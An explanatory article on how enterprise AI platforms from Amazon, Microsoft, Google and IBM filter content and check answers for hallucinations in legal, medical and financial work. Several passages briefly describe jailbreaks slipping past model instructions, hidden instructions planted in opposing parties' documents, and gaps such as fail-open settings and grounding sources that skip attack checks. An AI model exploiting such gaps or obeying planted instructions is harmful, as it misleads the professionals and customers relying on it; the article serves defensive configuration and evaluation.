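# Content filters and hallucination controls in enterprise AI for law, healthcare and finance

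## How an enterprise AI platform produces an answer and where it can go wrong

An enterprise AI platform is a software service that gives an organisation's staff or customers access to a large language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue a passage plausibly. Amazon, Microsoft and IBM sell such platforms, and many makers of legal, medical and financial software build on them. The platform adds filters that block certain prompts and answers, a search step that supplies documents, and automatic checks on the finished text. In most professional uses, a person also reads the answer before anyone relies on it. These controls exist for two reasons. Language models sometimes produce hallucinations, which are statements that are false or that their supposed source does not support. Law firms, hospitals and banks also work under rules that can make even a true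 answer unacceptable.

### From prompt to reader

Here are three invented requests to an enterprise AI platform. A hospital doctor asks for a discharge summary of a 74-year-old's five-day stay, to send to the patient's family doctor. An associate at a law firm asks whether a non-compete clause still binds an employee whom the firm's client dismissed without cause. A bank customer asks in the bank's chat window, "Should I buy your global equity fund?"

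Each prompt first goes through an input filter. Some content filters are classifiers, programs that sort text into categories and block or flag anything in a prohibited one. IBM's *Filtering foundation model content with AI guardrails* describes a classifier that splits the text into sentences and scores each between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be inappropriate. The filter acts when a score reaches a threshold, which the customer can adjust for hate speech and profanity. Other filters are guard models, which are language models trained specifically to filter content. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, Amazon's platform checks the prompt against all of the customer's policies in parallel. If the prompt triggers any of them, the user gets a preset message instead of an answer from the model.

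After a prompt passes the input filter, retrieval software searches a store of documents and gives the model the passages that look relevant. These come from the patient's chart for the doctor, from judgments and statutes for the associate, and from the fund's factsheet for the bank customer. Making the model answer from such passages instead of from what it learned in training is called grounding. The model then writes a draft, which goes through an output filter similar to the input filter. The platform may also run a groundedness check, which measures how far the supplied documents support the answer. AWS sells one that compares the draft with both the source text and the user's question, so it can also block an answer that is well supported but irrelevant. The platform then blocks the draft, masks parts of it or delivers it unchanged.

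In the last step, a person reads the output. The doctor and the associate are professionals who can check the draft against the chart or the judgment, but the bank customer reads the answer without a professional checking it first.

Real installations have gaps that this sketch leaves out. Redpanda, a software company whose gateway can run Amazon's checks, documents that the check for attacks on the model runs only on the input and the grounding check only on the output. It also says that a third check, which tests answers against formal rules, reports its findings but never blocks an answer. MuleSoft, which sells software for connecting business applications, rejects a request by default if Amazon's checking service fails or times out, but an administrator can switch on a "fail open" setting that lets the traffic through unchecked. Microsoft can scan the messages between an agent (a model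 that operates other software) and its tools, but its groundedness control is still in preview and has no effect on agents, even when a customer has added it to the agent's settings. AWS automatically updates the models behind its filters, so a measurement of how well a filter works can go out of date without the customer changing anything, and AWS advises customers to keep testing.

### Harmful, false, or against the rules

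Suppose the discharge summary tells the patient to take 5 mg of a blood thinner twice a day, but the dose in the chart is 2.5 mg. A filter built for Microsoft's four basic categories of harmful content (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm) won't catch the error, because the sentence contains none of them. A groundedness check has a fair chance of catching it, because it compares the sentence with the chart. But if a nurse entered the wrong dose in the chart, the summary will repeat it and still score well, because the check measures whether the chart supports the summary, not whether the chart is right. The law firm has the same problem when the model accurately summarises a judgment that a higher court has since overturned.

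Omissions are also hard to catch because a checker has no sentence to flag when, for example, a summary leaves out an allergy. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, a study of 100 emergency visits, found that models could write accurate summaries but were liable to hallucinate and to leave out clinically relevant facts.

Now suppose the bank's system replies: "Yes. The fund has returned 8% a year over the past decade, and its fees are below average." The content filter finds nothing offensive, and the groundedness check confirms that both statements about the fund match the factsheet. The answer may still break the rules, because the bank has recommended an investment without asking whether the customer has debts or needs the money next year. *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (Gehrmann, Huang and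 colleagues, 2025), a paper by staff of the financial data company Bloomberg, says that output in this sector has to be factual and also comply with rules on communication, including that recommendations suit the client and have a reasonable basis. Its list of risks therefore includes any answer about whether to buy, sell or hold. The paper also tested several guard models with the question "Should I buy SPY today?" (SPY is a fund that tracks the American stock market), and almost none reacted. Developers had trained those models to recognise things like violence, sexual content and crime.

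Content filters can also block appropriate text. A discharge summary after an overdose has to name the drug and the amount, but a self-harm filter may block the summary because of those details.

Vendors' terminology can obscure which checks a product performs. AWS's *Output Safety and Content Filtering* describes toxicity detection and fact checking as separate checks with separate aims, but groups both under "content filtering". IBM offers a single guard model whose detectors range from profanity to groundedness. A hospital that knows only that a product "has content filtering" can't tell whether the product would detect a wrong dose.

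### Why models hallucinate

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), by a team largely from OpenAI, gives the most developed explanation of hallucinations. It starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word of its training text, and shows that the model will make errors even if that text contains none.

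The proof compares writing with judging. Anyone who has a language model can use it to sort valid statements from invalid ones, by calling a statement valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. A model that sorts badly must also write badly:

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and err_iiv ("is it valid") is the share of statements it misclassifies when half are valid and half are random errors. |V|/|E| is the ratio of valid statements to erroneous ones, which is tiny for a birthday, where 364 dates are wrong for each one that is right. δ measures miscalibration, the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements it would classify as valid and their actual share of the text. Because pretraining pushes δ towards zero, a pretrained model will make false statements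 where it cannot distinguish valid statements from errors, especially about facts that follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It will rarely get a country's capital wrong, because capitals appear often in the training text.

Facts about a single patient appear in the training text once or never, so it makes sense to give the model the patient's chart. Models have also been notorious for inventing references to books and articles, even though real references recur in many places. Kalai and colleagues suspect that a neural network stores them less reliably than a database does. Retrieval does not eliminate errors, because a model can also misread the text it is given. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, describes a test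 in which DeepSeek-V3 was asked ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK" and answered 2 or 3 each time, when the correct answer is 1. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step before it answers, counted correctly. A wrong dose in the summary of a correct chart looks more like this counting error than a failure to recall a rare fact.

Developers then train the model further, partly to remove such errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing because of how benchmarks are scored. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, including "I don't know". A model that is 10% sure of an answer scores a tenth of a point on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining, so guessing always gives the higher average score. If a wrong answer lost L points instead, a guess made with confidence p would score p − L(1 − p) on average, which is better than abstaining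 only when p exceeds L/(1 + L). That threshold is 50% for a penalty of one point and 90% for a penalty of nine.

The researchers have evidence that accuracy scores reward the wrong model. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong, yet it scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports that o4-mini abstained on 1% of the questions and GPT-5-mini on 52%. The researchers also tested a method on four leading models in which the model generates two answers independently and abstains if they disagree. With Google's Gemini 3 Pro, correct answers fell from 71% to 61% of the questions, but the score with a one-point penalty for each error rose from 0.43 to 0.52, which implies that wrong answers fell from about 28% to 9%. A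 law firm would gladly accept that trade, but a leaderboard that counts only correct answers would show a decline. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in the prompt, the method raised the scores of all four models, even with no penalty for errors.

This shows that accuracy scores discourage fixing hallucinations, but it doesn't quite show that they cause the hallucinations in commercial products. Developers also train models on human ratings, which can have a similar effect. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that raters often prefer a fluent, confident answer to a hedged one, so a plausible invention can score higher than an admission of ignorance.

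Whether hallucination is inevitable depends on whether the model may decline to answer. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be correct on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues counter with a toy system that never hallucinates. It answers a fixed set of questions from a database, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. Both can be right, because the toy system avoids error by declining nearly every question. A more useful rule for abstaining could use the model's estimate of whether it is right. *The System Hallucination Scale* also cites findings that larger models are reasonably good at making such estimates, at least on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions.

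### Measuring a check

Suppose a groundedness check reads 1,000 draft answers, of which 100 contain a hallucination. All the counts here are invented.

| | Answers with a hallucination | Sound answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check flags the answer | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Check lets it through | 40 | 880 | 920 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The 40 bad answers that got through are misses, and the 20 sound answers that the check stopped are wrongful blocks. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are bad, 60 out of 80, or 75%. Recall is the share of bad answers that the check flagged, 60 out of 100, or 60%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60), or about 0.67. Flagging every answer here would give perfect recall but only 10% precision, and F1 would be just 0.18 because the harmonic mean stays near the lower figure. F1 also gives misses and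 wrongful blocks equal weight, which few hospitals would accept when a miss is a wrong dose and a wrongful block takes two minutes of a doctor's time.

These figures all apply to one threshold. A stricter threshold catches more bad answers but also wrongly blocks more sound ones. AUROC summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that a random bad answer gets a higher risk score than a random sound one. The table contains 90,000 such pairs (100 times 900), so a detector with an AUROC of 0.80 ranks 72,000 of them correctly. Guessing would give 0.5. AUROC is useful for comparing detectors, but it doesn't show how well each one would perform at the threshold a bank sets.

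The bank's customers experience the residual error rate, which is the share of delivered answers that are still wrong after the controls have acted. In this example, 40 of the 920 delivered answers are wrong, or 4.3%, down from 10% with no check. If a human reviewer then corrects half of the remaining wrong answers, the rate falls to 2.2%. A vendor can also lower the rate by withholding more answers, so it means little without the share of requests that got no answer.

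### Errors per sentence, per answer and per document

A document built from several answers is more likely to contain an error than any single answer. If 4.3% of answers contain an error and errors are independent, about 36% of the memoranda the associate builds from ten answers will contain at least one.

Real errors are not spread evenly across responses, which makes it risky to convert a per-claim error rate into a per-response one. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), gives both rates for the same models. For o3, 12.7% of individual claims were wrong, and 22.0% of responses contained at least one major wrong claim. For GPT-4o, the figures were 12.9% and 20.6%, so o3 was slightly better per claim but worse per response. For gpt-5-thinking, the two rates were nearly equal, at 4.5% and 4.8%. At roughly seven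 and a half claims per response, independent errors would have put a wrong claim in about 29% of its responses. Either most of its errors were minor or they were concentrated in a few responses, but the two rates alone are not enough to tell which.

The same arithmetic applies to the discharge summary. A July 2026 review, *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, reports that Asgari and colleagues examined 12,999 sentences of model-written clinical notes and found hallucinations in 1.47% of them. 44% of those hallucinations could have affected diagnosis or treatment. At that rate, a 40-sentence summary would contain about 0.6 hallucinated sentences on average. About 45% of summaries would contain at least one if hallucinations occur independently, and about 12% would if they occur in clusters of five.

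Error rates depend on the choice of prompts as much as on the unit of measurement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card from August, reports errors both per claim and per response, and one of its test sets consists of difficult medical, legal and financial prompts. On that set, the updated GPT-5.6 Sol had error rates roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI selected the prompts because models were likely to fail on them, and it warns that the rates do not describe everyday use.

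## The case for adjustable content filters

A criminal defence firm may need a language model to summarise a stabbing, while an online shoe shop using the same model would prefer that it not mention stabbings at all. A company that trains one general model for every trade can't know what each customer's staff have to read and write, so it sells a filter that the customer sets. AWS's product page *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes its filters as an extra layer, fitted to the use case, on top of whatever protection the model already has. Google's *Safety settings* gives the example of a video game developer, who may accept more dangerous-sounding dialogue than other customers would.

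A developer could also tell the model what to avoid in the standing instructions that precede every conversation. Google's *Safety (Responsible AI)* recommends using both instructions and filters, because a model may not follow its instructions and a determined attacker may write prompts that get around them, which is known as a jailbreak. The filter is a separate program that a jailbreak doesn't turn off, so Google calls its filters robust against jailbreaks. That seems a little strong, since an attacker might still get the model to phrase a harmful answer in a way the filter misses.

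A separate filter is also easier to change. Retraining a model to discuss wounds more freely would affect every customer, while a hospital can change its own filter setting in minutes. AWS lets customers use the same filter with models from OpenAI and Google, so a bank can switch models and keep its rules. Google's own filter is less separate from its models. According to Google's *Safety and content filters*, the adjustable filter has no version number of its own, and Google doesn't change it for a model already released but may change it for the next one. A hospital's test results should therefore hold until it upgrades its model, when it may get a different filter too.

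Adjustable filters also help auditors, because a compliance officer can't read a model's weights in the same way as a filter's settings. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces policy based enforcement for responsible AI* (2025) announced an access rule that rejects any request without the required filter. Since April 2026, a central security team has been able to impose its filters on every AWS account in the organisation, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026). The team must first fix a version of the settings, which individual accounts can't alter.

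Providers also point to agents, which may take dozens of steps to answer one request. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) argues that each step carries a different risk, so a single setting for the whole run fits badly. The service that AWS launched in June lets a developer choose which checks to run at each step. It returns numerical scores but never blocks anything, so the developer's own software decides whether to block the text, try again or, as AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* suggests, send it to a human reviewer.

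### What a customer can set

The four companies divide harmful content differently. Microsoft's categories are hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. AWS's *Block harmful words and conversations with content filters* lists hate, insults, sexual content, violence and misconduct, which covers crime and fraud. It has no self-harm category, so a hospital that wanted one would have to build it from AWS's other tools. Google's adjustable categories are hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content and dangerous content, meaning text that promotes or enables access to harmful goods and activities. IBM gives a single score for hate, abuse and profanity. Customers can add its guard model, Granite Guardian, which also covers violence and unethical behaviour, but only to check prompts.

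The defaults differ even more. Microsoft sets all four categories to medium for prompts and answers, but uses the stricter low setting for image models. IBM turns its basic filter on by default and leaves Granite Guardian off. Amazon customers have to create a guardrail, Amazon's name for a set of filters. The console's suggested settings are then medium for the five harm categories and high for attacks on the model, according to *AWS > Bedrock > Guardrail > Settings*, a template from Turbot, which sells tools for managing cloud accounts. Google turns its adjustable filters off by default for Gemini 2.5 Flash and every later model, and says these models are safe enough for most uses without them. If Google is right, many customers don't need adjustable filters, and the case for them is weaker than Microsoft's defaults imply.

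Microsoft, Amazon and IBM let customers set filters separately for prompts and answers. Google's adjustable filters apply only to answers, but customers can buy a separate product, Model Armor, to screen prompts. Customers may also want a filter to flag text without blocking it, which Amazon offers as "detect" mode. Google restricts access to its setting that returns scores without blocking, and its ordinary "off" setting returns no scores. Microsoft calls flagging "annotating", but a control on one of its agents must block as well as annotate.

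Denied topics let a company ban a subject by describing it in the company's own words. AWS's *Block denied topics to help remove harmful content* uses a bank as its example. The bank names the topic "Investment Advice", defines it in up to 200 characters and can add up to five sample phrases, such as "Should I invest in gold?" One guardrail can hold 30 topics. The investment topic would probably block the bank customer's question about the global equity fund. But AWS tells companies not to write exceptions into a definition, so the bank can't ban investment advice "except general explanations of what a fund is". AWS's sample definition includes inquiries about allocating money to generate returns, which might well cover a customer's question about which savings account pays the most interest.

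Word lists are cruder. Microsoft lets customers filter prompts, answers or both with their own lists or a ready-made list of profanities. Google offers keyword blocking through its data-protection service and warns that it can block too much. For subjects that a word list can't capture, Microsoft will train a custom category on the customer's examples, though it says these categories work well only in English. Google suggests having a second, cheaper Gemini model check whether each text is safe under the customer's written policy. This is the most flexible of these tools, but it adds cost and delay to every request.

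Filters for personal data matter more to a hospital than to most customers. Amazon's can reject a prompt that contains such data or mask the data in an answer, for instance when a call centre summarises its conversations. IBM fixes its filter's threshold at 0.8, and customers can only turn the filter on or off. Customers can't adjust Google's filter for sensitive personal data in answers. A discharge summary consists largely of personal data, so a hospital would want to test the personal-data filter first.

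Microsoft has the tightest rules on switching filters off. Any customer can adjust the thresholds but needs Microsoft's approval to turn off a harm category. According to its March 2025 documentation, Microsoft also required approval for annotating content without blocking it. IBM customers can turn a filter off by setting its threshold to 1, and Amazon customers by setting its strength to "none", unless a central team has locked the settings. Microsoft's own lock has a gap, because any filter settings given to an agent completely override those of the underlying model.

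### What "medium" means

Scores measure different things in these products. A severity score grades how bad the content is, assuming the classifier has understood it. A confidence or probability score measures how likely the content is to belong in the category.

| Product | What the dial measures | Strictest setting | Most lenient setting that still blocks | What "medium" blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
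| Microsoft | Severity of the content | Low | High | Medium and high severity |
| Amazon, guardrail | Confidence of the classifier | High | Low | Medium and high confidence |
| Amazon, scores for agents | Strength of match, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2 | A low threshold | A high threshold | No such setting |
| Google, through its programming interface | Probability and severity | Block low and above | Block only high | Medium or high on either score |
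| Google, through its web console | Probability only | Block most | Block few | Medium and high probability ("block some") |
| IBM | Likelihood of harm, per sentence, from 0 to 1 | Near 0 | Just under 1 | No such setting |

Filters can make opposite decisions depending on whether they act on the probability that a text is harmful or on the severity of the harm. In an invented example, a blunt post-mortem report might have a 0.95 probability of counting as violent content but a severity of only 0.3. A veiled threat to a witness might have a severity of 0.9 but a probability of only 0.3, because the classifier can't tell whether it is a threat. With a threshold of 0.5, a filter that acts on probability blocks only the report, while one that acts on severity blocks only the threat. A rule in Google's programming interface blocks text if either score reaches the threshold, so it would block both.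 Google warns users of one version of the interface that this version acts on probability alone, so seriously harmful content can pass if its probability is low.

Filtering by severity suits professional text better than filtering by confidence, at least in principle. Legal and medical documents contain many passages that are unmistakably about injury but only mildly graphic. A lenient severity setting can let these through while blocking incitement to murder. A confidence setting can't separate the two, because the classifier may assign both the same confidence. However, the advantage depends on the classifier grading severity correctly, and a severity filter doesn't show the customer the classifier's confidence in its grade.

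Amazon now sells adjustable controls based on confidence and others based on severity. AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* explains that a guardrail's low, medium and high strengths act on confidence. The newer scores for agents measure severity, except for personal data, where the service returns a confidence score. AWS's *Score definitions* states that severity is a property of the content and doesn't measure the model's certainty. A firm that moves from one product to the other therefore can't carry its old setting across.

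Amazon and Microsoft also use the same labels in opposite ways. "High" is the strictest filter strength at Amazon, but at Microsoft it is the threshold that blocks the least, since it stops only the most severe content. Microsoft's documentation now wrongly calls "low" the least restrictive setting, even though it says that "low" flags everything from low severity upwards. The March 2025 version correctly called it the strictest. An administrator who trusted the newer label would choose "high" to protect patients and get the weakest filter available without approval.

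Google's documentation is inconsistent about defaults. Its current guide says the programming interface uses both scores unless the customer chooses otherwise. Google's *SafetySetting*, an older reference that the company no longer updates, gives probability alone as the default. The current guide also says the filters are off by default for recent models, but a code sample in the same guide marks "block medium and above" as the default. Customers would be safer setting both the method and the threshold explicitly.

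### An injury claim under two settings

Suppose the associate at the law firm moves to personal injury work and asks for a summary of a claim. The file contains this passage: "The defendant kicked the claimant in the groin until he stopped moving. Surgeons removed the left testicle." These details are appropriate in a law office, and a summary without them would be useless.

On Microsoft's scale, mentions of sexual anatomy and medical diagnoses count as low severity in the sexual category. In the violence category, personal accounts of violence without violent intent are low, but graphic depictions "at medium intensity" are medium. The sentence about surgery is therefore probably low, and the one about the kicking could be low or medium. Microsoft also has a "safe" grade for terms used in contexts such as medicine, history and science, but the example contexts it gives for violent text don't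 include law.

| Microsoft's setting | "Surgeons removed the left testicle" (probably low) | The kicking, if low | The kicking, if medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (strict) | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Medium (default) | Passes | Passes | Blocked |
| High (lenient) | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Under the strict setting, the associate gets an error message that names the category, and under the lenient setting, a summary. The default setting could produce either result, depending on how severe a rating the classifier gives one verb. If the assault was sexual, even the lenient setting may not produce a summary, because detailed descriptions of violent sexual abuse are rated high severity. A firm that represents rape victims may need Microsoft's approval to turn that category off. Photographs in the file are rated on a separate scale, with wounds and surgical treatment as safe, crime scenes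 as medium severity and graphic injuries as high.

Amazon defines violence as glorifying physical harm or threatening to inflict it, and the claim does neither, so a classifier that followed the definition closely would have little confidence that the claim was violent. The claim should pass a filter set to low strength, which blocks only high-confidence matches, but a high-strength filter would block it even on a low-confidence match. AWS's *Example configurations, results, and scores* shows how the newer service would report such a text, with a sample result of 0.8 for violence and 0.2 for hate. If the claim got those scores, a firm that blocked text at 0.6 or above would stop it, while one that blocked only at 1.0 would let it through.

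Google's adjustable filters have no violence category, and a court document is unlikely to count as promoting dangerous activities. The main risk is that the classifier mistakes the injury for sexual content, but the claim would still reach the model because the filter doesn't read prompts. IBM's basic filter looks for hate, abuse and profanity, so it might allow the description of the kicking but would flag a witness's account of what the attacker shouted. At a threshold of 0.2 the filter might stop even a mild insult, and at 0.9 probably only the crudest abuse. If the witness statement is in the prompt, IBM withholds the whole prompt from the model. If the model repeats the words in its summary, IBM replaces the flagged text with a notice that potentially harmful content has been removed. If that text includes the defendant's threat to the claimant, the summary may lose the claim's best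 evidence.

All of these filters would work better if their input showed that a request came from a law firm. AiSeek's *Amazon Bedrock adds session-aware guardrails in gated preview* (2026) describes checks, announced on 29 November, that use the application's standing instructions and the earlier messages in a conversation. So far they cover attacks on the model and security threats, but not violence or sexual content.

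### Which settings suit which work

A lenient setting for violence and sexual content makes sense for lawyers who handle injury or criminal cases. It should cover both prompts and answers, because the lawyer pastes in evidence that the answer has to repeat. The filter against attacks should stay on, since documents from the other side could contain hidden instructions to the model. Microsoft's check for hidden instructions in documents was off by default in March 2025, so a firm may have to turn it on.

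Hospital staff need similar freedom, especially on self-harm, so that they can document overdoses. Choosing filter settings for a patient chatbot is harder. Microsoft's example of low-severity self-harm text is a request for advice from someone who has thoughts of self-harm after a friend's suicide. With a strict filter on prompts, that person would get an error message. The hospital would do better with a lenient filter on prompts, a strict one on answers, and software that sends any flagged prompt to a staff member.

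A bank's customer chat can filter both prompts and responses strictly, because few customers need to discuss violence when they ask about banking. It also needs a denied topic for investment advice. The bank's fraud investigators, however, may ask how a particular scam works. Amazon's misconduct category includes requests for information about defrauding people, so investigators need a more lenient setting for that category than customers do.

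A bank's or law firm's own security team may object to lenient settings. Trend Micro, a security company, has an automatic audit rule that marks an Amazon guardrail as high risk if the filter for any of the five harm categories is set below medium, for either prompts or answers. A law firm that had correctly set its violence filter to low would fail this check. The firm should record why it chose the setting, or someone may raise it after the next audit.

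### The accuracy figures that providers publish

Amazon's headline claim for these filters is that they help customers block "up to 88%" of harmful multimodal content, meaning text and images. The figure appears on the product page and in AWS's April 2026 announcement. It is a maximum, and neither page identifies the test material or the strength setting. The product page also advertises a figure of 99% for a different check, which tests whether answers follow formal rules.

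The 88% is recall, the share of harmful texts that a filter blocks. Enterprise AI World's *AWS Introduces New Policy Guardrails for Safeguarding GenAI* reported it as accuracy, the share of all texts that a filter sorts correctly. Suppose 50 of 1,000 texts are harmful. A filter that blocks nothing has 95% accuracy but zero recall. A filter with 88% recall blocks 44 of the 50. If it also blocks 2% of the harmless texts, or 19, then 70% of what it blocks is harmful. If it blocks 10% of them, or 95, the share falls to 32%. Amazon's figure could describe either filter, and a law firm would find the second one close to unusable.

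The other three companies publish less about how accurate their filters are. Microsoft's product page for its safety tools has no accuracy figure. Microsoft says it has trained and tested the text filters in eight languages, warns that quality may vary in others and tells customers to do their own tests. Google acknowledges that its adjustable filters sometimes block harmless content and miss harmful content, but doesn't say how often. It describes misses as "extremely rare" when a second Gemini model does the filtering, but gives no figure. IBM's guide to its filters gives no rates for misses or wrongful blocks at any threshold.

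A professional buyer would need to know how often a filter misses harmful content and how often it blocks legitimate content, for each category at each setting, measured on documents like its own. None of these pages gives these figures, so the buyer has to rely on independent tests or run its own. Flag-only modes make that fairly easy. A law firm could run a thousand old case files through Amazon's filter in detect mode and count how many it would have blocked at each strength. Nearly every file is legitimate, so this would give the rate of wrongful blocks. Measuring misses takes more work, because the firm would have to assemble harmful examples itself.

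## The case for tying answers to source documents

The main defence against factual errors is grounding, which means giving the model source documents to answer from. Even a well-configured content filter won't stop a bank's assistant from quoting the wrong savings rate. A model that answers without source documents may draw on anything in its training text, and nobody can check its answer without researching the question themselves. If the software first gives the model the account's terms, the model only has to find the right sentence and restate it. A person or a program can then compare the answer with that sentence.

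Grounding also supplies facts that are missing from the model's training data. Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* notes that this data includes only public information available at the time of training, so an organisation has to provide anything private or newer. A bank that changes a rate can replace one document instead of waiting for a new model. If the search finds nothing, the software can report that to the customer, whereas a model without source documents often produces a guess.

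All of this depends on the right sentence reaching the model, which takes several steps.

### From the contract file to the answer

Suppose the law firm associate's client is an engineering company with 400 employment contracts on file. Clause 14.1 of the dismissed employee's contract bars him from working for a competitor for 12 months. Clause 14.2 lifts the bar if the company dismisses him without cause, so under this contract he can work for a competitor immediately.

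Before anyone asks a question, software splits each contract into passages, often of a few hundred words, because searching short passages is more precise than searching whole documents. If a cut separates a ban from its exception, a search may return one without the other. Developers reduce this risk by overlapping the passages or cutting at headings. Even then, a clause on page 30 can be separated from a definition on page 2 that changes its meaning.

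The next step is the search. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. It does the same with the associate's question, and the search returns the passages with the highest cosine similarity:

$$\text{sim}(q,p)=\frac{q\cdot p}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert p\rVert}$$

Here q is the vector of the question and p the vector of a passage. The value is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. But a passage can be similar to the question without answering it. The other 399 contracts contain almost the same ban, so the search may return clause 14.1 from a colleague's contract. It may also miss the exception if clause 14.2 refers to "termination other than for misconduct" and never mentions competitors. Many systems therefore add a keyword search, which handles names and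 clause numbers better, and restrict the search to one client's or one patient's file.

Comparing vectors is fast but imprecise. The search may return 50 passages, and a slower model called a reranker then processes the question together with each passage and keeps the best five or so. If five near-identical passages stating a ban outrank the passage stating its exception, the model that writes the answer never receives the exception.

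That model writes its answer and cites a passage for each statement. It can misread a passage, mix up two contracts or fill a gap from its training data. It can also cite a real passage that doesn't support the statement, because it generates citations the same way as the rest of its text. The citation is still useful because the associate can open the clause and read it in a few seconds.

If splitting, searching, reranking and answering each go right 95% of the time, and their failures are independent, the whole process goes right only about 81% of the time. An automatic groundedness check can help catch errors in the last step but hardly any in the first three, because it compares the answer only with the passages the model received. If the model received the ban but not the exception, the check will give a high score to the wrong answer that the employee can't work for a competitor.

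### One wrong digit

A typical groundedness check splits the draft into claims, which are statements small enough to be true or false on their own, and compares each claim with the sources. Some checks use a classifier trained to judge whether one text follows from another, and others prompt a second language model. The software gives each claim a score, combines the scores, and compares the result with a threshold.

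In an invented example, a hospital's model drafts a short discharge summary for a 74-year-old patient. The patient's chart lists a 40 mg dose of furosemide, a drug that removes excess fluid, but the draft lists 80 mg.

| Claim in the draft | Entry in the chart | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Five days in hospital with heart failure | Heart failure; admission 3 May, discharge 8 May | 0.97 |
| Weight fell from 71 kg to 67 kg | 71 kg on 3 May, 67 kg on 8 May | 0.98 |
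| Furosemide 80 mg once a day | Furosemide 40 mg once a day | 0.10 |
| No known drug allergies | No known drug allergies | 0.95 |
| Family doctor to see her within a week | Family doctor review within 7 days | 0.95 |

The check has found the error, but whether it stops the summary depends on how it combines the scores. The average is 0.79, so the summary would pass at a threshold of 0.7 and fail at 0.85. A longer summary, with 19 sound claims averaging 0.96 and the same wrong dose, would average about 0.92 and pass at both thresholds. Diluting the error this way makes no sense for a hospital, because the wrong dose is as dangerous in a long summary as in a short one.

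A check that acted on the lowest score would block both versions, but it would also block more sound summaries. If it wrongly gave low scores to 2% of sound claims, each independently, it would block about a third of error-free 20-claim summaries. For a discharge summary, it is probably better to highlight the low-scoring claim and let the doctor compare it with the chart.

The example also assumes that the check can detect the difference between 40 and 80. The two lines are otherwise identical, so a check based on similar wording would give the wrong dose a high score. Before relying on such a product, a hospital could change one digit in a few hundred old summaries and count how many the check stops.

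### Amazon's two scores

Amazon's contextual grounding check scores each response separately for grounding and relevance. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* gives the example of a bank whose list of fees includes a 23.99% charge for paying a credit card bill late. If a customer asks about the card's transaction charge and the reply is 23.99%, the reply is relevant but ungrounded, because 23.99% is the late fee. If the customer asks what a checking account costs and the reply correctly gives the card's late fee, the reply is grounded but irrelevant.

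The bank sets a minimum for each score, from 0 to 0.99, and can block or only flag responses that fall below either one. A minimum of 1 is invalid because it would block everything. AWS suggests a high minimum for financial products that customers use directly. Its tutorial *Use Guardrails to prevent hallucinations in generative AI applications* sets the minimum at 0.85 for grounding and 0.5 for relevance. The user guide doesn't explain how the check produces a single grounding score, so the bank can't tell from it whether one wrong figure would lower the score less in a long answer than in a short one.

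The relevance check is easy to pass because it processes a response in chunks and counts the whole response as relevant if any chunk is. If the bank's chat window shows the text as the model writes it, the customer may also read an irrelevant answer before the check flags it.

The check has two tiers, Classic and Standard. Classic lowers the grounding score for anything not stated in the source, including reasonable inferences and conversational phrasing. The first line of the discharge summary could score lower because the chart contains two dates but not the words "five days". Classic works in English, French and Spanish, and AWS doesn't support it for conversations. Standard accepts reasoning and conversational replies, and it scores differently worded versions of the same answer more consistently. It covers the same languages as Amazon's Standard content filters. For conversations and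 reasoning on this tier, AWS suggests starting with a threshold of 0.7.

The bank's chat window needs the Standard tier, but the default is Classic. If a developer later updates the guardrail without specifying the tier, it reverts to Classic. The same response can score differently on the two tiers, so the bank could start blocking different answers without changing its thresholds. Standard also requires the customer to let AWS process checks in other regions, which matters to a hospital with rules about where patient data may go.

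Length limits affect law firms most. The check accepts up to 100,000 characters for the source text, 1,000 for the question and 5,000 for the response. The response limit is roughly 800 words, which is enough for many discharge summaries but not for a full legal memorandum. Pasting a long clause into the question would exceed the 1,000-character limit.

When a developer marks text as a grounding source, the guardrail doesn't run its other checks on that text, including the one for attacks on the model, unless the developer also marks it for them. A firm that feeds in the other side's documents should mark them for the other checks too, because they may contain hidden instructions.

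### Microsoft's corrections

Microsoft's check returns a yes-or-no flag for ungrounded text and the percentage of the text that is ungrounded. A hospital can act on the flag even if one wrong dose makes up a tiny share of a summary. A fast mode gives the result without an explanation, while a slower "reasoning" mode explains what is wrong with each ungrounded segment. According to Microsoft, the reasoning mode required customers to supply their own copy of GPT-4o in November 2024. Developers also choose a task (summarising or answering questions) and a subject (medical or generic), but there is no separate setting for law or finance.

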